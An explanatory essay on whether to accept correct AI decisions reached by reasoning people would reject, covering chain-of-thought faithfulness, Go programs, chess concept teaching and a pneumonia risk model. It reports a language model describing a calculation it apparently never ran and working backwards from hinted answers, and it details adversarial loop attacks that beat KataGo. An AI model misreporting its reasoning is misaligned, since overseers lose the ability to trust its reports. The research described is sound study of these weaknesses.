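# Should we accept correct AI decisions reached through reasoning humans would reject?

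## What it means to be right by reasoning people would reject

Suppose a clock stopped at 9:12 yesterday and a passer-by glances at it today at exactly 9:12. The passer-by now holds a true belief about the time and has a decent reason for it, since wall clocks are mostly right. Bertrand Russell's *My Philosophical Development* (1959) gives this as the stock example of a true belief that is not knowledge. Hetherington's *Knowing What Knowing Is* (2018), which supplies the 9:12 detail, traces the case to a book Russell published in 1948. OpenStax's *Knowledge*, a textbook chapter, sets beside it a much older example from the Indian Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, in which a desert traveller sees a mirage of a pool in a valley and concludes that the valley holds water. It does, but the water is underground, out of sight.

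Artificial intelligence (AI) systems choose moves in games, read medical scans, prove theorems, score loan applicants and advise people about their lives. Their results are often correct, in some fields more often than those of human experts. Yet they may reach those results by a method that people cannot follow, would not have used, or would call mistaken or unjust. A stopped clock sometimes shows the right time, but only by coincidence, so it is no good as a clock. When an AI system has been right thousands of times, it is much harder to tell whether its strange method is reliable or has only happened to give correct answers in the cases where people used it.

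### The decision, the process and the explanation

People arguing about such cases often confuse the decision, the process that produced it and the explanation offered for it. The decision is the system's output, such as a move, a diagnosis or a number. The decision process is whatever inside the system produced that output. The explanation is an account of that process, and it may come from the system itself, its maker or an outside researcher. Outcome agreement means that the decision matches the correct one, or the one people would have made, regardless of what produced it. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision, and many plausible explanations do not.

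A simple addition shows the difference between a decision, the process that produced it and the explanation given for it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how one of the company's Claude language models (systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own) added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, the other worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the columns and carrying the 1. The decision was right and the process was sound, although unusual, but the explanation described a valid method that the model had not used. Anthropic suggests that this mismatch arose because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the arithmetic itself without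 such a guide.

When the researchers gave Claude a harder problem, finding the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but they could find no trace of it. If they hinted at an answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. Their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so the missing trace is weaker evidence that Claude misreported its reasoning than the backwards working, which they did observe.

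Many current models write out a "chain of thought", a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models reason, collects evidence against treating these steps as the decision process itself. In one experiment, researchers reordered the options in multiple-choice questions. The models' answers often changed with the order, but their written reasoning gave plausible grounds that didn't mention it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes a milder view, arguing that any explanation in ordinary language compresses what it describes, so one that leaves out an influence may be incomplete without being false. This is a fair defence of omissions, but it does little to justify reporting a calculation that the model apparently never ran.

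Studies that count right answers with wrong reasons grade what models write, which may not match how they reached their answers. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 pieces of written reasoning from three small models and found that 50 to 69 per cent of correct answers, depending on the model, came with reasoning below the study's quality threshold. The model with the highest rate was a relatively strong one, possibly because it wrote more and so had more room for slips. Larger models do better. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot falsified definitions of technical terms. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught about 96 per cent of them with or without its reasoning mode, but its stated reasons were almost always correct only when the mode was on. Neither study settles how often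 the process itself was at fault, because a model can give a bad explanation for an answer it reached by a sound process, just as Claude gave a schoolbook explanation for an answer it reached by an unorthodox one.

### Four ways of rejecting reasoning

Someone who rejects a system's reasoning may mean any of four things.

1. They cannot follow it. A network flags a card payment as fraud by combining thousands of numbers, and nobody can restate the combination as a reason.
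2. They could follow it but would not have chosen it. Asked which month comes six months after August, a language model adds 8 and 6, gets 14, and converts 14 to February.
3. They judge it mistaken. A pupil reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes.
4. They hold that it uses something forbidden. A lender's model predicts defaults accurately, partly from the applicants' ethnicity.

The month example comes from a real model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8, then translating 14 into February. The model represents the months in a circle, but it does not find the answer by moving round it. The researchers tested this by copying pieces of the model's internal state from one problem into another. The state from "6+8=", placed in an unrelated question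 about months, tended to make the model answer February. The state from "six months after August", placed in an addition problem, tended to make it output 14. (Transfers from months to addition gave the predicted sum in over 60 per cent of cases, counting a stray 114 as a 14.) *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, attributes this to the network's limited number of parameters, which leads training to favour using the same machinery for several jobs. The method is odd, but the arithmetic is valid, and few people would think less of the answer because of it.

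A pupil can correctly reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. Trivial cases aside, the trick works on only three other fractions below one made of two-digit numbers: 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. When we call the pupil's reasoning mistaken, we predict that it will go wrong elsewhere. Someone who objects to a lender's use of ethnicity need not predict any errors. Ethnicity may really help to forecast who will repay, and the lender's model may stay accurate for years, but a person who thinks lenders must not use this information will still object just as much. Better test results can therefore answer the objection that the reasoning is mistaken, but not the objection that using it is wrong.

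People who cannot follow a process do not yet know whether they would have the other complaints. The fraud detector may be using a sound method, making a blunder or relying on a forbidden factor. A process that people cannot follow even when they can inspect it is usually called "opaque", which is different from "secret". *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical paper on methods in astronomy, describes a black box as something whose inputs and outputs are visible while the reason for the outputs is not, and adds that restricted access can also keep people from understanding a model. A five-line scoring formula that a company refuses to publish is secret but not opaque, because anyone who saw it could quickly follow it. A large neural network would still be opaque if every number inside it were published.

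### Four ways of being correct

"Correct" needs to be defined as carefully as "reject". People can sometimes check a result without knowing how it was produced. For example, anyone can add 36 and 59 on paper, and anyone who doubts a claimed pair of factors of a large number can multiply them together. Finding the factors may have been far harder than checking them, so a result that is easy to check can still be valuable.

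In other cases, we can judge a decision only by what happens later, such as whether it rains or whether a borrower repays. This takes time, and the evidence may be one-sided. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so it can identify its mistaken loans but not its mistaken refusals.

Where neither kind of check is available, researchers often use expert agreement as the standard. They may count a reading of a scan as correct if most radiologists on a panel agree with it. But experts can share a mistake, and a system that noticed something the whole panel had missed would be marked wrong.

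Some decisions have no agreed standard of correctness. Informed and decent people disagree about how long a particular prison sentence should be, or whether a particular person should leave a secure job, and no later event shows who was right. A system can still reach outcome agreement on such decisions, but only in the weaker sense that its decision matches what certain people would have decided.

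### When the reasoning is the evidence

Asking whether to accept a correct decision reached by bad reasoning assumes we know the decision is correct, which we seldom do in practice. A passer-by who learns that the wall clock has stopped can disregard this if they also have a working watch. Without a watch, they no longer have any reason to think it is 9:12, though it may still be, since a bad reason for a belief does not make the belief false.

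The reasoning behind an AI decision matters less when people can establish without it that the decision is correct. It may still matter for other purposes. Someone affected by the decision may care how it was reached, and the decision's legitimacy, meaning whether that person has reason to accept it even if they disagree, may depend on the reasoning. But when the reasoning is the main evidence that a result is correct, people who reject the reasoning also lose their grounds for calling the result correct. This is true of a legal opinion on a question that no court has decided, and of much advice. Someone who finds the argument in such an opinion worthless can't comfortably call the conclusion right without another argument for it.

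Most of the interesting cases lie between these two. Nobody can check today's decision, but people have checked thousands of earlier ones from the same system, and nearly all were right. Philosophers called reliabilists hold that a method that usually yields true beliefs justifies them, even if nobody can say why it works. Even on that view, someone has to decide whether today's case is the same kind as the earlier ones. The pupil who crosses out digits has a perfect record on four fractions, but that doesn't show the method will work on a fifth. For AI systems, this is partly a technical question that depends on how people build them.

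### Trained models and changing conditions

A programmer can write software that answers questions about months using a rule: number the months, add the number of months to count forward, then subtract 12 until the result is 12 or less. Anyone who reads the rule can see that it works for adding two months or two thousand.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that trained models learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions. Most are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Training begins with weights that do nothing useful. The developers' software feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made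 the error smaller. It repeats this for billions of examples. The trained network may answer questions about months very well, but no one has written a rule about months, so there is none to read in the code.

The opacity comes more from the trained network than from the training procedure. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first course often program the training procedure themselves. They cannot, however, survey everything that governs the finished network's behaviour. This is close to the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of epistemic opacity, on which *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) relies. Under that definition, a process is opaque when a scientist cannot know all the factors that bear on whether it licenses a claim. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes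 "prediction opacity", which concerns the function the network learned, from "learning opacity", which concerns how training arrived at it.

Researchers disagree about how opaque the largest models are. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's researchers have shifted from the long-term aim of fully understanding networks to work that could help with safety sooner, partly because they worry that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Both could be right, because researchers could know what most neurons respond to without knowing why the model made a particular decision.

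Developers usually cannot confirm that a model is reliable by reading it, so they test it. They train it on one set of examples, the training data, and measure it on another set they have held back, the test data. Holding examples back helps them distinguish learning from memorising. A model that has learned something general will do well on both sets, while one that has only stored the training answers will do badly on the test. How well performance on known cases carries over to new ones is called generalisation. If test questions leak into the training data, the score no longer measures generalisation.

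Even an honest test covers only certain kinds of new cases. The usual theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, meaning roughly the same mix of cases in the same proportions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, calls this assumption a contract and gives the example of a medical model that moves to another hospital, where the task is the same but the patients and equipment may differ. Such a change between testing and use is called a distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a vision model that learned from daytime pictures and then has to work at night. The distribution of inputs, p(x), has changed, but the probability of each label for a given input, p(y|x), has not. In other cases the labels change, as when new knowledge alters what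 counts as an instance of a disease.

The model that adds 8 and 6 to find February shows how much measured accuracy can depend on the mix of cases. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that the model answers every question correctly when the two numbers add up to 12 or less, but that its accuracy is 36.3 per cent over a range of sums running up to 96. A developer who tested only the small sums would have recorded a perfect score, which would have been a poor guide for a user asking which month comes twenty months after October. Feucht and colleagues located the failure by taking the internal state from month questions the model had answered wrongly and moving it into addition problems. The correct sum came out 63 per cent of the time, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to turn a number such as 30 back into a month. A wider test would have exposed the weakness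 without examining the model's internal state, but it would not have shown which step was failing.

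## Go programs: a winning move that experts doubted, and losses to simple tricks

The language model that adds months scored perfectly on one range of sums and badly on a wider one. Programs that play the board game Go have a similar gap on a much larger scale. They beat the best professionals in ordinary games but can lose to an amateur who knows the right trick. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A connected group of stones comes off the board if the opponent fills every empty point next to it.

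### Move 37

AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played the second of five games against Lee Sedol in Seoul on 10 March 2016. Lee was a South Korean professional with 18 international titles. On the game's 37th move, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side nearer the centre. Teachers tell young players to do this only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo did it on the fifth, which is usually thought to give the opponent too much secure territory along the edge.

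DeepMind's David Silver, who was in Seoul, recalls in an interview that players were so shocked by the move that they suspected the team member placing the program's stones of a mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints his account beside a new one from Marc Lanctot, who helped build AlphaGo and watched from London. The colleague narrating the game there stopped in surprise, then tried to work out why the program had chosen the move. For the next hour or two, the people watching there were unsure where the game was going. Michael Redmond, a professional commentating in English, called the move "creative" and "unique", and Lee took unusually long to answer it. AlphaGo's team put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) traces that figure to DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis.

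Lee resigned after 211 moves, and AlphaGo went on to win the match 4–1. Silver credits move 37 with winning the game. Another professional, An Younggil, admired Lee's reply and thought the lead changed several times afterwards. AlphaGo played 106 moves in that game, and the result alone doesn't show which of them won it. The win is therefore good evidence that AlphaGo was a strong player, but much weaker evidence that move 37 was a good move.

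### How the search reaches an unlikely move

AlphaGo combined two kinds of neural network with a search. The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability. AlphaGo's developers first trained it on about 30 million moves by strong players on an internet server to predict what such a player would do next. They then improved it through games against itself. The value network estimates who will win from a given position.

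The search builds a tree of possible continuations. It starts from the current position, follows one move after another until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, and evaluates that position. (AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game.) It then passes the evaluation back to every move on the path and starts again from the top. Each pass counts as one "visit" to the moves along the way. At each step down the tree, the search follows the move *a* with the highest value of this formula, which programmers call PUCT:

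Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the visits to that move so far, and P(a) is the prior probability the policy network gives it. N is the number of visits to the position, n(a) is the number that went to this move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior probability and few visits. It shrinks as the search visits a move and grows slowly while the search visits other moves.

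Suppose a position has only two moves. Results run from −1 (a certain loss) through 0 (even) to +1 (a certain win), and c is 5. The familiar move has a prior of 0.9999, and its results keep averaging 0.04. The strange move has a prior of 0.0001, and its value counts as 0 until the search tries it.

| Visits so far, all to the familiar move | Familiar move's score | Strange move's score |
|---|---|---|
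| 100 | 0.535 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.090 | 0.050 |
| 22,000 | 0.0737 | 0.0742 |

By about 22,000 visits, the strange move has the higher score, so the search tries it. If the evaluation is −0.2, the search returns to the familiar move, having wasted one visit. If the evaluation is 0.30, the strange move scores above 0.30 against about 0.07 for the familiar one, and it gets the next visit too. As long as evaluations of deeper positions stay near 0.30, the strange move gets nearly all further visits, and after another 22,000 or so it has had more than the familiar move. AlphaGo played the move with the most visits. A tiny prior therefore delays a move but doesn't rule it out, provided the search runs long enough to reach it.

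The one-in-10,000 figure estimated how likely a human was to play move 37, and it didn't directly measure whether the move was good. Commentators who doubted the move judged it much as the policy network did, from experience of what strong players do, and they couldn't run the search AlphaGo used next.

AlphaGo also maximised its probability of winning and ignored the margin, a slightly different aim from the one experts use as a rule of thumb. It would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points. Later in the same game, commentators took its 167th move for a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a chance. An suggested that such slack-looking moves might be better read as declarations of victory.

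### Why the result was easy to accept

Both players accept the rules of Go before they start, and those rules determine the winner regardless of how either player chose their moves. Nobody had to understand move 37 to know that AlphaGo had won. All five games ended in resignation, but anyone could have counted the points. The loser had agreed to play and no third party had anything at stake, so DeepMind owed nobody a justification. Few decisions outside games can be tested as easily or as conclusively.

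Deciding whether to accept a single move as advice is harder. A shoulder hit on the fifth line may be excellent for a program that will find the right follow-up 40 moves later, but poor for a person who will not. The score also covers only games that have been played. AlphaGo's successors won an enormous number of games, but those wins did not establish that they understood Go better than people do in every respect.

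### Beating KataGo with a loop

KataGo, a similar open-source program released in 2019, learned by playing against itself. Its single network has a policy output, which learns to imitate the result of KataGo's own search, and a value output, which learns to predict who wins. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

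KataGo's weights stayed fixed throughout training, and the adversary learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. A program that plays itself can use its own policy network to predict its opponent's replies, but the adversary's search used KataGo's network. The researchers let the adversary query that network about any position but gave it no access to the weights. The adversary began with random weights and would have lost every game against a full-strength opponent, so they first trained it against early snapshots of KataGo. As its win rate rose, they moved it on to later snapshots and then to versions that searched more.

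The first adversary exploited the scoring by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while a few of the adversary's stones were still inside KataGo's territory. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, that territory did not count. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Many Go players would call this a technicality. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the outcome, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

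So they trained another adversary, which won by capturing stones. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's website, describes one of its games. KataGo has surrounded some of the adversary's stones, and they look dead. From move 74, the adversary starts to use them. Over more than 100 moves, it encircles the KataGo stones around them while leading KataGo to join those stones into a closed loop. Until move 189, KataGo could still save the loop, and the game, with a reply that someone who had played for a few months might find. It doesn't, and the adversary captures the whole loop. In such games, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

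The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate to be much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Yet the adversary is a weak Go player. *Human games*, another page of the team's site, records that Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly.

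Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy himself. Playing online under normal conditions and without a computer's help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the strategy against several other leading programs. The adversary itself did poorly against programs other than KataGo, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, whereas Pelrine understood the idea behind the strategy and could adapt it to an unfamiliar opponent.

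### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the encirclement was already under way. This worked well against the original adversary, but the adversary began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) also trained adversaries against later versions. The table gives win rates for loop attacks from both studies and from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the second team. Except in the first two rows, the researchers trained a new or updated adversary for each version.

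| KataGo network | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, before the repair | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues also tried two more thorough defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns improving over nine rounds. The final defender could beat every earlier attacker, but it lost 42 per cent of games to the last one even at 65,536 visits. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, beat it in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, though only 4 per cent at 4,096. The other defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that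 it might therefore evaluate a group's safety by a local method that fails on large loops. The researchers trained a strong program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but an attacker still beat it in 78 per cent of games.

Researchers also found an unrelated weakness. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, playing as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The attack beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but more search protects against it better than against loops.

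KataGo's developer offers an explanation in the discussion under *Beyond the Board*. Loops are rare when the program plays itself, so training includes too few examples. There are also a vast number of varieties, which differ in the size of the loop, the state of the stones inside it and how many empty points each group still touches. An attacker needs to find only one that KataGo misjudges. The shape used in the gift attack is found in ordinary games, but it is nearly always harmless there, and the network's predictions stay the same when the repetition rule changes.

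Tseng and colleagues tested no networks newer than May 2024, and KataGo has kept training since. A recent release added support for transformers, which play better with the same amount of computation, but the vision-transformer result gives little reason to expect this change alone to fix the problem. It is still unclear whether today's networks would withstand a newly trained attacker.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match that PC Gamer headlined *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. He started each game with a two-stone advantage. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report citing South Korea's Yonhap agency, says this was worth 18.5 points and gave him a 99 per cent chance of winning the deciding game. Shin had five hours and KataGo had 20 seconds a move. He settled as much of the board as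 he could early on, avoided fights and protected his lead. Shin needed two extra stones to beat KataGo with this orthodox play, whereas Pelrine, using the loop, had beaten it after giving it nine.

羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a newspaper report on the second game, says that when a Go program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent backs off, because the program almost certainly has an answer ready. Backing off is usually wise against KataGo, but the loop attack works because KataGo sometimes leaves a group undefended when it has no answer.

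### What the winning record covered

Enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for about three years as a sparring partner and to analyse their games, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. KataGo's record was long and genuine, but it came almost entirely from games in which both sides were trying to play good Go, and such games seldom produce large loops. An adversary deliberately creates a distribution shift by steering the game towards positions that the record barely covers.

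People who learn Go pick up a general idea of when a surrounded group is dead, and they apply it to loops without special training. KataGo's judgement agrees with theirs on ordinary shapes but fails on loops, so it has probably learned something narrower, perhaps a shortcut that works in the positions common in training. People disagree about how much narrower. One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes two possibilities. KataGo may almost have the human concept, with a bug or two that further training could remove, or it may misjudge so many kinds of position that someone can always find another. The attempts to repair it so far favour the second. KataGo still misjudged some loops after nine rounds of attack and defence, although most of the reliable attacks that Tseng and colleagues found do involve loops.

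Nobody can play millions of games against a frozen copy of a human champion, as these researchers did with KataGo. If someone could, the champion might turn out to have odd weaknesses too. Generations of professionals had, after all, dismissed fifth-line shoulder hits. This helps excuse KataGo for having a blind spot, but it is a weaker excuse for this particular one, because near-beginners can handle the positions KataGo loses, and a human who lost a big group this way would be on guard in the next game.

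AlphaGo and KataGo have chosen winning moves against opponents who play normally, so a player reviewing such a game has good reason to trust KataGo's evaluation, even of a move that looks absurd. If there is a large loop of stones on the board, KataGo's estimate of a 99 per cent chance of winning deserves far less trust. Players know about this weakness only because a research team looked for failures, since more ordinary wins would not have revealed it.

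### Whether people can learn the programs' ideas

Another way to accept strange reasoning is to learn it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess. They looked for directions in the network's internal activity associated with AlphaZero's plans. They kept those that a second program could learn from examples and that carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They illustrated each remaining direction, or "concept", with a set of chess positions.

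Four grandmasters tried to solve a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then tried new positions drawn from the same concepts. All four improved, from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. Three of the players faced 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth faced 16, so the gains amount to only five, three, two and one extra puzzles. There was no comparison group, so some of the gain could come from practice or from easier positions in the second test. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, and the grandmasters sometimes noted its move and then chose another.

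The players' comments are at least as informative as their scores. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to provoke a pawn advance, and planned to bring it back afterwards. The advanced pawn weakens the defence around Black's king, which justifies a detour that looks like a waste of time. In one line, this weakness lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the idea clever and explained why the pawn mattered. The grandmaster then found AlphaZero's plan in two of four new positions from that concept, having found none before. Teaching failed for another concept, which involved valuing space above material. A player who had solved one example beforehand rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one.

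Press and Golubev tested whether language models could explain a chess program's moves. They gave each model positions that follow from an engine's best move and from a weaker alternative, and asked for a feature that tells the two groups apart. A good feature should also work on positions the model has not seen. When asked directly, models tended to name incidental features such as "Black has a pawn on d6", and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1 per cent. It scored 29.6 per cent when it first collected features that occur more often in winning positions than in losing ones, and then chose from those. Fifteen titled players preferred the explanations from the second method about 60 per cent of the time, with a margin of error that just includes an even split. Press and Golubev say they measure whether an idea is useful, not whether it reproduces the engine's reasoning, so a player could learn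 good chess from these explanations without finding out why the engine moved as it did.

Professional Go has changed since 2016. Silver describes how AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own. Professionals now study and play these new openings. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examines professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measures how much the fate of one area of the board depended on others. Players now keep more of the board unsettled at once, as the engines do. The rise peaked between 2016 and 2019, but it began around 2008, when much weaker programs were appearing, so AlphaGo cannot be the only cause. Professionals have adopted the programs' style faster than they have learned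 the calculation needed to play it safely. Human error rates still climb as unresolved fights accumulate, while those of the engines seem to stay low.

Experts in other games have also been selective about copying programs. Dharna and colleagues report that Libratus, a poker program that beat leading professionals in 2017, sometimes bet many times the amount already on the table. Good players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players, who make them for no reason, but many have since adopted them. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the strategy game Diplomacy, was more cautious about an opening used by Meta's program Diplodocus, which played Germany as a naval power and relied on France not to attack. He accepts that the opening gets very good results and suspects it would improve his own average. He still does not play it in full, because he hates the thought of throwing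 away a game he would otherwise have done well in.

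## Medical models that predict well from the wrong signal

KataGo probably misjudges large loops because its training games contained so few of them. A medical model, by contrast, can learn from thousands of patients, predict their outcomes accurately, and still give dangerous advice, because those outcomes depended on how doctors treated the patients. The best-known example comes from an American pneumonia project in the 1990s.

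### The asthma rule

Many people with mild pneumonia can recover at home on antibiotic tablets, which is more comfortable and much cheaper than a hospital stay. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), a later paper from the project, reports that hospital care costs on average 18 to 28 times as much as care outside hospital. The researchers wanted a model to help doctors pick out patients whose risk of dying was low enough for them to stay at home.

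*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each record held 46 findings, such as age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352, of whom about one in ten had died. All eight models did well, and their error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Telling most of them apart reliably would have taken tens of thousands more patients, and in some cases millions. Seven of the eight could pick out the tenth of patients they rated safest, about 435 people, of whom at most two had died.

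Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, recalls that the neural network was the most accurate model. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the network beat logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted findings, by about 0.02 on these patients. On another dataset, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77.

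A third method produced rules that people could read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example that a systolic blood pressure below 60 means high risk. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that the program also learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so the team asked the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals probably admitted them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

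The rule does not appear in the 1995 and 1997 papers. Its explanation is the doctors' informed guess, which nobody seems to have checked against treatment records. The pattern itself is better supported, since Caruana and colleagues found it again in the same data two decades later.

The team concluded that if the rule learner had found the pattern, the network must have found it too. They knew several ways to fix that, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients. But they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that no one knew to look for. For example, if pregnant women also received especially vigorous care, the network might recommend sending them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. That model had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but its asthma weight was a single number they could see and change.

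The 2015 study partly supports this caution. Its new model adds up separate scores for each finding and for ten pairs of findings, and people can view each score as a graph. A total score *s* corresponds to a risk of 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so one extra point raises a 10 per cent risk to about 23 per cent. The model reached an AUC of 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Besides asthma, it treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and the researchers suspect that early and aggressive care explains these too. The 1990s team had not noticed either pattern. The old network may have learned them as well, since it was trained on the same patients, but nobody has shown that it did.

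A doctor can repair the newer model by setting the asthma score to zero or higher and leaving the rest alone. Caruana advises against deleting asthma from the data instead, presumably because the model could still learn part of the pattern from related findings such as wheezing. The repair should make the model do slightly worse on the test, since the asthmatic patients in the test records did die less often, so a team that chose its model by test score alone would pick the dangerous version.

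### When a prediction decides who gets care

Suppose that a hospital treats 1,000 asthmatic and 1,000 other pneumonia patients. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Patients (1,000 in each row) | Care | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | Ordinary ward | 110 |
| With asthma | Intensive care | 50 |
| With asthma | At home | 250 |

The records contain only the first two rows. A model trained on them predicts a 5 per cent risk of death for asthmatic patients. Its developers test it on other patients from the same hospital and find that about 5 per cent of those with asthma died. The hospital then sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 6 per cent. All 1,000 asthmatic patients go home, and 250 of them die instead of 50.

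The model estimated P(death | asthma, usual care), but the hospital needed P(death | asthma, care at home). A million more records of usual care would only make the first estimate more precise. If the hospital retrained the model after that year, the model would learn a risk of 25 per cent, and asthmatic patients would go back to intensive care. They would do well there, so the model would predict a low risk for them again after the next retraining.

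Cooper and colleagues, the Pittsburgh researchers, had seen the general danger. They explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They had no records of patients treated at home, and they thought it would be unethical to choose at random who went to hospital. They suggested a trial that would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the model's advice. Such a trial could expose the problem with the asthma rule, because it would measure what happens to patients when their doctors receive that advice.

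An insurer could properly use the unrepaired model. Caruana points out that a company setting aside money for future claims wants to know how many patients will survive under the care they actually get. The asthma rule improves that forecast, so whether the model is correct depends partly on what people use it for.

### The cause and its proxy

Asthma in these records was a proxy for fast, intensive treatment. A proxy accompanies the cause of an outcome and can stand in for it. A model that relies on a proxy is using a shortcut if the proxy predicts the right answer in the available data but isn't what makes that answer right. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) uses a stricter definition from 2020, which limits shortcuts to rules that work on standard tests and fail in real conditions. The looser definition is more useful here because nobody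 knows during testing whether a rule will fail later.

A hospital might X-ray its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that leaves a small mark in the corner of the image. Suppose model A diagnoses pneumonia from cloudy patches in the lungs, while model B uses only the mark. If the mark appears in exactly those test images that show a patch, the two models will give the same answers, including the same mistakes, and any score based on their answers will be the same for both.

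Let *a* be model A's accuracy and *q* the share of images in which the mark and the patch agree. If their disagreements have nothing to do with A's mistakes, model B's accuracy is

a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

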